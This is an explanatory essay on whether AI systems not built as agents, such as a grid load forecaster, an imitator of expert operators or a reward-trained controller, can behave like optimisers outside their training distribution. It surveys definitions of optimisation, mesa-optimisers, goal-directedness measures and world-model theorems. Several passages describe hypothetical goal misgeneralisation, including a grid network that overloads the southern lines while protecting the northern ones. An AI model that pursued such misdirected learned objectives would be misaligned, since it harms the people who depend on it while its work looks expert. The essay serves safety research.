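# Optimiser-Like Behaviour in AI Systems Not Designed as Agents, and Whether It Persists Outside Their Training Distribution

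## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Engineers build most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training a program, which means showing it many examples, or letting it practise, and adjusting it until it performs well. Some of the resulting systems are agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Many others are built for tasks such as forecasting demand, labelling images, continuing a text or copying what an expert would do, and their designers give them no goal in the world, no planning component and no direct power to act. Researchers in AI safety ask whether one of these systems can still behave as if it were steering towards an outcome, and whether it would continue to do so in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

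Three claims about a system are easy to confuse: that it is competent, that some process inside it searches for good options, and that it pursues an outcome in the world. A sudoku program is competent and searches through candidate digits, but it has no effect on anything beyond the puzzle. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to keep people from assuming that a competent system pursues an outcome.

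### Training, policies and distributions

A neural network passes its input through layers of connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that learning algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Engineers measure how bad the mistakes are with a number called the loss, and they usually lower it by gradient descent. This method calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

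Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses the example of computing the square root of two. A computer can do this by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2). If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.001 moves x to 1.004. After several hundred such steps, x settles near 1.41421. Training a network is the same procedure with millions or billions of weights in place of x.

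When nobody knows the right answer in advance, engineers can score results instead. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The system's policy is the rule that determines what it does from what it observes. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, so training can favour an action that is rewarded only much later. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distinguishes the policy from the learning algorithm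 that updates it. After training, the policy runs without that algorithm, so rewards no longer change it.

The training distribution is the range of situations a network encounters during training, together with how often each occurs. Training tests the network's behaviour repeatedly, but only in those situations.

### One network, three ways to train it

Take a network that recommends switching actions to the operators of an electricity grid. Operators must keep every transmission line below its thermal limit, and one cheap way to do so is to disconnect or reconnect a line, which reroutes the power. The physics makes this delicate. As van der Sar and colleagues explain, the power from a disconnected line spreads over the remaining ones and may overload them in turn, and failures can cascade from there. The network could come in three versions:

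- The forecaster learns to predict load, meaning how much power consumers will draw. A fixed table, written by engineers, pairs each forecast with a recommended switch.
- The imitator learns from records of expert operators. Its loss is low when it recommends what the expert did.
- The outcome-trained version practises in a simulator, and its reward is the number of minutes of blackout it avoids.

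Real systems sometimes mix these. For a 2020 grid-control competition, one team trained a network called Junior to copy a greedy tutor program, which takes whatever action looks best for the next step. They then used Junior as the starting point for a second network, Senior, which learned from reward.

None of the three versions contains a planner, though some other grid controllers do. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) studied controllers built around Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates branching sequences of future moves and concentrates on the promising branches. We know these controllers perform search because it is part of their design.

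### What "non-agentic" can leave out

"Non-agentic" can mean at least four things: the system's training signal is not based on any outcome in the world, its architecture has no planner, it has no power to act, or it keeps no memory from one use to the next.

The forecaster lacks all four, but a system can easily lack just one. If the outcome-trained version controlled the switches and kept a log of its past decisions, it would lack only a planner. A tree-search controller with the same log and reward lacks only the power to act if it can only advise. If it can act but its log is wiped after each use, it lacks only memory. An imitator that feeds a planner, keeps a log and controls the switches lacks only an outcome in its training signal, although the operators it copies had one in mind. The outcome-trained version, as first described, fits the label loosely at best, because its reward depends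 on blackouts but it has no planner and doesn't control the switches.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw a similar lesson from existing systems. They grade each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (causal impact on the environment), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect only the game. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy but higher on the other three. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on everything except generality, on which it scores 2.

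Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy at 2 rather than 0, because a system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who take it. An operator who approves every recommendation does little to stop the network from controlling the switch. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that tools or memory can change the same model's profile, so "non-agentic" describes a deployment as much as a network.

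### Behaviour that homes in on a target

Flint offers a definition of optimisation that does not depend on anybody's intentions. An optimising system, for him, is a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The square-root program qualifies. Overwrite x with 3 while it runs and it still returns to 1.41421, where most software would crash or print a wrong answer. (The basin has an edge, and a nearer one than Flint's description suggests: overwrite x with −1 and the program settles on −1.41421.)

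A team of builders with a blueprint also qualifies, because they replace any walls removed overnight. Billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Flint treats the property as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom after a push unless a barrier stops it. If a robot has the task of getting the ball down, the barrier no longer matters much.

A definition of an optimiser should exclude Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no optimising itself. A designer did the optimising, and the cap is the product. The cap would count as an optimiser if the only test were whether there would be less of some result with the thing absent or scrambled, since without the cap the water would escape. Flint's definition correctly excludes the cap, because nothing brings back a water molecule that is put outside the bottle.

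The test also fails in the other direction, by missing systems that do optimise, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which borrows a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. For example, a power grid might have a backup controller that takes over the moment the main one fails. Removing the main controller would then make no difference to blackouts, even though it may be steering the grid all day.

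Neural networks, like bottle caps, are products of optimisation, so heavy training is not by itself evidence that a network optimises anything. Flint gives the example of a network that identifies faces in images, which he counts as an AI system but not an optimising one. On the grid, the test is to treat the lines, operators and neural network as one system, trip a line, shift some load, and see whether the system returns to a state with no overloads. If it does so from many starting points, its behaviour is optimiser-like. Flint's definition does not identify which part is responsible, and he thinks there is often no answer. A tree, for example, grows back after losing its trunk, and no single part of it does the optimising. The definition also does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target must be, so some cases will remain borderline.

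### A search inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser by its mechanism, as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets this definition. If it produces a network that also meets the definition, they call the network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*). A plainer name is internal optimiser. The network's objective is whatever criterion happened to give good results during training. No programmer wrote it down, and it need not match the loss or reward.

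A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A ball in a valley satisfies Flint's, though it does no search. A network that compares several candidate answers internally before printing one satisfies the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, but it may not push the world towards any particular state. The forum post *An oversight in Risks from Learned Optimization* bases an objection on this. It points out that search algorithms are common and mostly harmless; simulated annealing, for instance, helps to predict protein structures. A network could run something similar as an intermediate step, and it would be a mistake to treat the objective of that step as the purpose of the whole network.

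The objection is partly unfair, because Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they only assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. But it does apply to anyone who concludes that a network has an objective because it contains a search. It also matters what the search ranges over. A search over the possible meanings of a word is very different from a search over sequences of switching actions and their effects on a city.

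### When one decision is too many

A poor forecast on a mild afternoon costs some money, but a poor recommendation in a heatwave, with two power lines already out, may black out a region. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes such cases in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. If the world changes in a low-stakes situation, the system does badly for a while, but engineers can retrain it on the new data before its mistakes add up to much harm.

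Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, T the total number of decisions, and k the number the system makes before engineers can retrain it on the latest data. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

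A rough calculation shows how strongly the bound depends on k. A grid controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With daily retraining, and taking the constant as one, the bound is tighter than the trivial one (every decision incurs the full ρ) only after 288² decisions, or 288 days. With weekly retraining, this takes almost 39 years. Bounds of this kind have been proved only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks do not have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

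In a high-stakes domain, the problem is ρ. If a single decision can do irreversible harm, retraining comes too late, and the system has to be right the first time it meets a new situation. Grid operators already work to a similar standard, N-1, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Retraining corrects only the errors that show up in the training signal, and Christiano describes a world that gets worse in many small ways, none of which humans can understand.

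### Three results in an unfamiliar situation

Suppose the outcome-trained version learned on a simulated grid where blackouts nearly always began with overloads on the lines feeding a northern city. Then a cluster of data centres opens in the south, and the power flows no longer resemble any in the simulator. The neural network might give erratic advice, continue to prevent blackouts, or skilfully keep the northern lines within their limits by shifting power onto the southern lines until those fail.

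A broken network and a misdirected one can both cause a blackout, but Flint's definition separates them. When a northern line is overloaded, the misdirected network always brings it back under its limit, while the broken one does nothing so consistent. Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a system is trained in mazes where every door is red. Rewarding it for reaching a door is then indistinguishable from rewarding it for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained system may navigate expertly to the red objects. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have since produced it in experiments. On a grid, it would also be the hardest of the three results to notice, because the network's advice would look expert until the southern lines failed.

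Some people doubt that every kind of system can fail in this way, and an exchange under the forum post *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* helps explain why. The post's writer, who admits to being confused about the subject, distinguishes running a search as part of a task, such as finding the largest number in a list, from acting on the outside world in pursuit of a goal. Ordinary training on right answers might well produce a system that runs searches, but the writer sees no reason why it would make the system pursue goals in the outside world.

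A commenter, drawing on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked how anyone would make such a harmless thing, for example a giant look-up table that gives a powerful optimiser's answers on some set of inputs. In practice, a process strong enough to find those answers would probably produce something that is also a powerful optimiser in many other domains.

The writer was not persuaded, and argued that a question-answering model given a question far outside its training distribution will either answer well or break and answer badly. The writer thought it would be very strange for the model to start changing the state of the world instead, but made an exception for a model that learns, from reward over time, to keep up a good conversation. Such a model's outputs affect what the other person says next, and therefore its own later inputs. This training already rewards influence on the world, and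 in a new situation that influence could be misdirected.

By this reasoning, the forecaster belongs with the question-answerers. The outcome-trained version belongs with the conversationalist, because each switch changes the flows the network observes five minutes later, and the reward covers those later minutes too. The imitator is harder to place because its loss scores one recommendation at a time, but the people it copies were trying to influence later flows.

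All of this is intuition rather than experiment, and the writer limited the reassuring half to question-answerers that train offline, on a fixed stock of data. The retraining that Christiano relies on in low-stakes settings can break that condition. For example, a forecaster that retrains every week learns from load figures that its own forecasts may have influenced.

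## Does behaving like an optimiser require an optimiser inside?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings, but a system's behaviour is usually much easier to observe. If a certain kind of behaviour guaranteed that a system searches internally, or at least models its surroundings, we could tell without examining the network's internals. Establishing such a guarantee requires an exact test for the behaviour and a proof linking that behaviour to some internal structure. Researchers have proposed several tests and recently proved a few theorems.

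### Agents and devices

Most of the tests go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described strategies for predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what we know about how the system is built. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Ascribing a desire to a falling stone doesn't help, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

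Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs straight to outputs. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

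where A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations and D is its probability under the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the cell in front and the last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. The test classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, at odds of more than 200 million to one. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of about 900 to one. The odds in favour of an agent were even higher for a triangle that took 66 steps over a route that needs only 36. The test classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls.

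These verdicts depend on which explanations the observer considers. For example, one triangle headed for a balloon, then changed course and went to another balloon. It counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for agents that change their minds.

Classifying a system as an agent also doesn't show how it produces its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without its usual tree search. The network just reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

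### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on what a system actually does may class a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

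The paper's main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. A mouse that is after the cheese and a mouse with a habit of turning right will both head right, so nobody can tell them apart. If experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left, while one with the habit will keep heading right.

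By this standard a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, though, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, similarly, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes.

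If someone swapped the wiring of two switches on the electricity grid, the outcome-trained network would keep recommending the old switch until it was retrained. Whether to count the training process as part of the system depends on the question being asked. For a network already in use on a grid that has just changed, the frozen policy matters, and most frozen policies fail this test however well they steer in familiar conditions. The exceptions would be policies that learned to adapt. A network that trained on many differently wired grids and keeps a log of its recent decisions might detect from the log that a switch is having the wrong effect.

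### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, which says how good each outcome is,

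MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. In each one, s is what the system observes, d is what it chooses and k is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Each comparison policy π′ reaches some level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible, so a system can count as having a goal even if it pursues that goal badly.

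Suppose a system makes a single choice between two switches, one of which is better for avoiding overloads, and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The π′ that predicts it best also picks the better switch 90 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for a coin flip. The system's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A system that always picks the better switch scores 0.69, and one that picks at random scores 0.

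The score measures the strength of evidence for the goal-directed model over coin flips. If the system makes 20 such choices and gets 18 right, its behaviour is almost 1,600 times as likely under the goal-directed model. The score ignores direction, so a system that picks the worse switch 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits the aim of detecting behaviour unlikely to be accidental, and that anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases can add a minus sign.

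They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes pushes the system towards the cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. When they enlarged the goal region instead, an optimal policy's score for the true goal also fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were the goal.

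Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect, which is an important advantage when measuring systems that only predict. But the score depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. A system may also be strongly directed towards an outcome nobody thought to measure.

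The worst limitation of MacDermott and colleagues' measure for this subject is that it covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. They note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. A high score on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and they suggest that understanding the network's mechanism might be a better guide.

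### The look-up table

The *Agent-Structure Problem* page on the forum LessWrong collects attempts to settle whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure, usually involving search, that makes them agents. In 2019, the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He conceded that neither term had a precise meaning, and mostly doubted that anyone could define them in a way that made the claim both true and useful.

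The obvious counterexample is a giant look-up table like the one in section 1, with a row for every possible series of observations. It behaves exactly like an agent but only looks up rows. Garrabrant replied, much as the commenter in section 1 did, that producing such a table may take an agent-like search. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought the program to your attention. He wanted the definition broad enough to include evolution, which would cover a wasp that always responds to the same stimulus in the same way.

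This reply makes the conjecture too weak when applied to trained networks. If evolution is enough to satisfy it, gradient descent presumably is too, and every trained network has that in its history. The conjecture would then be true of a network whether or not the network itself searches for anything.

A better argument against lookup tables is their size. A grid with 20 lines, each connected or disconnected, has about a million configurations, so a table with a row for every sequence of ten configurations needs about 10⁶⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. A network that behaves as well as the table must compress it, and the compressed version might have to look like an agent.

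Alex Altair built a version of the problem around this idea in 2024. He imagines running many policies in many environments, then discarding those that perform badly or have too long a description. The limit on length removes the lookup tables. He hopes that the surviving policies have more agent structure (a world model, a planning module and a representation of values) as the performance standard rises. The environments must vary, because following the left-hand wall would always succeed if they were all mazes without loops. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, since he has not defined "structure", and he would be just as excited by a disproof.

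John Wentworth's 2022 version is more demanding. He considers systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states despite interference, and wants to show that they very probably contain a world model and a search process. One reader suggested the example of a thermostat that can hold its temperature even while a hostile civilisation tries to cool the room. Wentworth wants the search process to be a separate part of the system that takes in a problem, outputs a plan, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest. He would not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had such a part.

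An optimiser may not have separate parts, such as a distinct world model. A program could sample a guess about the world, use it to improve its plan slightly, discard the guess and repeat. With enough computation, it would arrive at much the same plan as a program with a distinct world model, even though nobody would ever find such a model in its memory.

### Why the mechanism matters in unfamiliar situations

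A table of recommended switches has no row for a grid whose power flows have changed, but a network that models the flows and searches for a safe switch might find one it never recommended in training. Similarly, a child who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot recall the answer to 13 × 7, but could work it out after learning long multiplication.

This is good news only if the search has the right objective. In section 1, the misdirected network protected the wrong lines, overloading the southern ones to spare the northern ones. A look-up table could hardly have done this, because it takes some knowledge of how power flows.

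Real networks may lie somewhere in between. One view, summed up in the title of the forum post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026), is that large language models contain an enormous number of small procedures, each doing a little computation. One commenter expected any good behaviour built from such procedures to hold only on the training distribution. Another replied that humans mostly rely on shallow rules of thumb too.

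### A world model that competence requires

Nobody has proved Wentworth's claim, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about one half of it. The paper shows that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent chooses an action in each state. P is the probability that taking a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent observes the state fully, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of all the values of P.

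The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and the number of steps is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem puts no conditions on the agent's training or architecture.

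Given such an agent, one can calculate an estimate of P from its choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can offset lower competence, so an agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving each goal, has the same bound of 0.07 at depth 901.

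### How to read the model off the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know the probability that disconnecting a certain line, in a certain state of the grid, overloads its neighbour. The agent's first action commits it to either "at most r overloads" or "more than r". It must then return to that state ten times and disconnect the line each time, and it succeeds if the option it committed to turns out to be true.

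If the true probability of an overload is 0.3, the chance of at most two overloads in ten repetitions is about 38 per cent, so the agent should commit to "more than two". The chance of at most three is about 65 per cent, so for r = 3 it should commit to "at most three". The questioner can find this switch by raising r from zero. An optimal agent switches at r = 3 only if the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and the range narrows with more repetitions.

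An imperfect agent can choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which makes the point where it switches between them less exact. It has less room for error when their probabilities are far apart. In this example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must still choose correctly at both r = 2 and r = 3.

The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of these either-or goals. The method also worked when Richens and colleagues broke its assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error in the extracted model still shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

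### What the agent need not know

The bound is weakest, in relative terms, for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 per cent and an agent with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent this competent could still treat the event as impossible. In a high-stakes domain, knowledge of such a transition is what one would most want to guarantee, since it might start a cascading failure.

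Agents that care only about the next step do not need to know any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that one cannot extract even a rough world model from the policy of an optimal *myopic* agent, whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. To choose between two switches, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether their chances were 90 and 60 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent.

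The theorem shows only that an agent can succeed at one-step goals without a world model; myopic systems may still have one. A load forecaster, for example, looks no further than its next prediction, but it is itself a model of part of the world.

Richens and colleagues argue that an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), proves much less than its famous claim that anything which successfully controls a system must be a model of it. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and the theorem's interpreters call those fixed responses a model. But the response could be the same in every state. If one setting of the switches were best in all conditions, a controller that always chose it would be a "good regulator" yet contain no information about the grid.

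Handling new goals is also different from handling a new environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that this takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar environment. In ordinary operation, for example, a line's current and temperature rise together, and a network can plan well if it predicts both. If a storm then cools the line, the network must have learned that current heats the line and that cooling the line does not reduce the current. The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment, so it offers no assurance about situations in which the environment itself has changed.

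### Weaker assumptions

The 2025 theorem does not cover agents that randomise, see only part of their environment or perform unevenly, as real agents often do. Three papers from 2026 relax these restrictions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose at random between actions, provided δ is below one half. There is a simple reason for that limit. An agent that flips a coin between the two sides of an either-or goal has at least half the best possible chance of success, and it doesn't need to know anything about the probability in question. Below the limit, randomising hides surprisingly little. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 repetitions, the error bound is about 0.08. (Repetitions are not the same as depth: Cifuentes counts two sub-goals for each repetition and one for the first action,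 which makes the depth 201.)

Uneven performance is a more serious difficulty. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state and is not optimal cannot keep to a single failure rate as goals get deeper, because at some depth there will be a goal at which it does worse. They therefore assess an agent's world model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An agent can be reliable about the few steps a task depends on, such as logging in to a website, and badly wrong about everything else.

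For the transitions that pass, their error bound is tighter. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.08 at depth 11, compared with 0.24 for the earlier bound. But at that failure rate it never falls below about 0.03, however deep the goals. A more serious problem is that their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input. Engineers can use it to confirm that an agent is right about something they already know, but not to learn about a part of the grid that nobody has measured.

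*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) changes the approach more radically. Nayebi proves what he calls selection theorems, Wentworth's term for results that derive an agent's internal structure from its performance. His agents need to perform well only on average over a set of tests, each of which is a bet on whether a certain event will follow a certain series of actions.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. Always betting on it wins 80 per cent of the time, and always betting against it wins 20 per cent, which is three quarters lower. If an agent's success rate is no more than 5 per cent below the best possible, so at least 76 per cent, it makes the wrong bet at most one time in fifteen. An agent with low average losses can therefore tell likely events from unlikely ones, at least where the odds are clearly different from even.

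The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. The grid's instruments might give identical readings on two afternoons, even though on one a line has been running hot for an hour and has an 80 per cent chance of tripping, while on the other the chance is 20 per cent. A network with no memory has to bet the same way on both, and so loses on average at least 37.5 per cent of the best possible success rate. An agent that does better must have retained some information about the past hour. This partly answers a question Richens and colleagues left open, about what an agent must learn when it can't observe everything.

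Nayebi's results depend on the choice of tests. The tests must include enough bets with clear odds, and the right answer must vary, or an agent could do well by always betting one way. In the partly observed setting, simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, and measuring it takes a series of bets at different odds. An agent need not learn a distinction that no test covers. The use of averages is also a problem in high-stakes domains, because an agent can have an excellent average and still be completely wrong about a situation that makes up one test in a thousand.

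### A model is neither a search nor a goal

All of these theorems establish predictive structure. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An impossibly large look-up table that listed the agent's choice for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. The method for extracting the probabilities relies only on what the agent would choose, so it would recover exactly the same world model from the table, even though the table does no planning. By Wentworth's standard, the agent-structure problem is still open.

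The theorems also don't show that a system has a goal of its own. The agents in the 2025 theorem pursue whatever goal a user gives them, much as a navigation app plans a route to whatever destination is entered. None of the three versions of the grid network fits that description, since none takes a goal as input. In Nayebi's partly observed setting, the bets don't affect the environment, so a pure forecaster could pass the tests by predicting well.

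A world model still matters, because an accurate one is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective with no further training in the environment, as Richens and colleagues point out. A network could therefore have most of what it needs to steer a grid without having any goal for the grid, and a fairly simple planner, added by an engineer or learned in training, could supply the rest. Researchers have had to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has learned such a planner. They have had to identify what it pursues by watching it in situations where several possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

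## Why might training produce an optimiser that nobody designed?

If searching through options is the easiest way to do well on a task, training could produce a network that searches, even if its engineers didn't intend it. Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect this on some tasks. Their argument was theoretical because they thought internal optimisers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

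### When search is the cheaper solution

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Picking the best of 1,024 switching plans therefore takes ten bits. This optimisation can happen during training, as gradient descent adjusts the network's behaviour. It can also happen each time someone uses the network, if the network itself compares plans.

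Work done in training has to cover every situation the network will meet, while work done on the spot only has to cover the current one. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training supplies P bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching uses up f(x) of them. The rest goes into habits and has to stretch over all N situations, so each situation gets

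(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With ten kinds of situation, the best x is 5, which raises the total for each only slightly, from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 200 kinds, the best x is 100, which doubles the total for each from 50 bits to 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that each configuration needs completely different behaviour. On a real electricity grid, "take load off the hottest line" is good advice in many configurations. One habit can cover all of those, so the effective N may be far smaller than the number of configurations.

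Their second argument is about compression. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, but a short program can find a path through any maze. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it might produce the general maze-solver even though it only used one maze. Training does seem to favour simplicity. Engineers often penalise large weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. Limited size also favours short programs, since a small network has no room for a long list of special cases, although one that is too small can't hold a search algorithm either.

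Two other features of a task or network could make an optimiser more likely. Memory lets a network store intermediate results and continue a long computation. Predicting people may also matter, because people plan, and a network that models planning well could reuse the same computation to make its own plans. This second feature applies most to the imitator among the three grid networks from section 1.

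Hubinger and colleagues also list conditions that count against an internal optimiser:

- The model is a table that learns the answer to each input separately. Such a model can never be an internal optimiser.
- The task is narrow, so a few habits are enough.
- Training penalises slow computation, which pushes the work back into training.
- The network has no memory, so it must finish each computation before it gives an output.
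- Gradient descent can't reach the search algorithm by small steps that each improve performance.

The last of these could be decisive. Half a search algorithm may be useless, because a network that generates candidate switches but can't compare them gains nothing from generating them. But some parts are useful alone. A network that predicts how power will flow after a switch can give better advice without any search, and it then has less left to learn before it can search.

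### The case for learned shortcuts

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes the main alternative. A direct optimiser works out the best answer to each problem when the problem arrives. An amortised optimiser learns, from many examples of problems and solutions, a function that maps a problem directly to a solution. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each use afterwards takes little. In the grid competition entry from section 1, the tutor program was a direct optimiser and Junior was an amortised one.

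With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would still reproduce the pattern of solutions in its data, as exactly as possible. Millidge's example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain people's guesses about such a book but not the book itself, so a better model of the data produces better imitations of those guesses.

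Millidge therefore expects direct and amortised optimisers to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Given more computing power, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas an amortised one extrapolates from past solutions and will probably stay close to them or fail. The distinction is less reassuring for a network whose internals nobody has examined, because direct optimisation might be the best way to produce the right answers. Millidge accepts that amortised training could create a direct optimiser in this way, and that we might then overestimate the system's safety.

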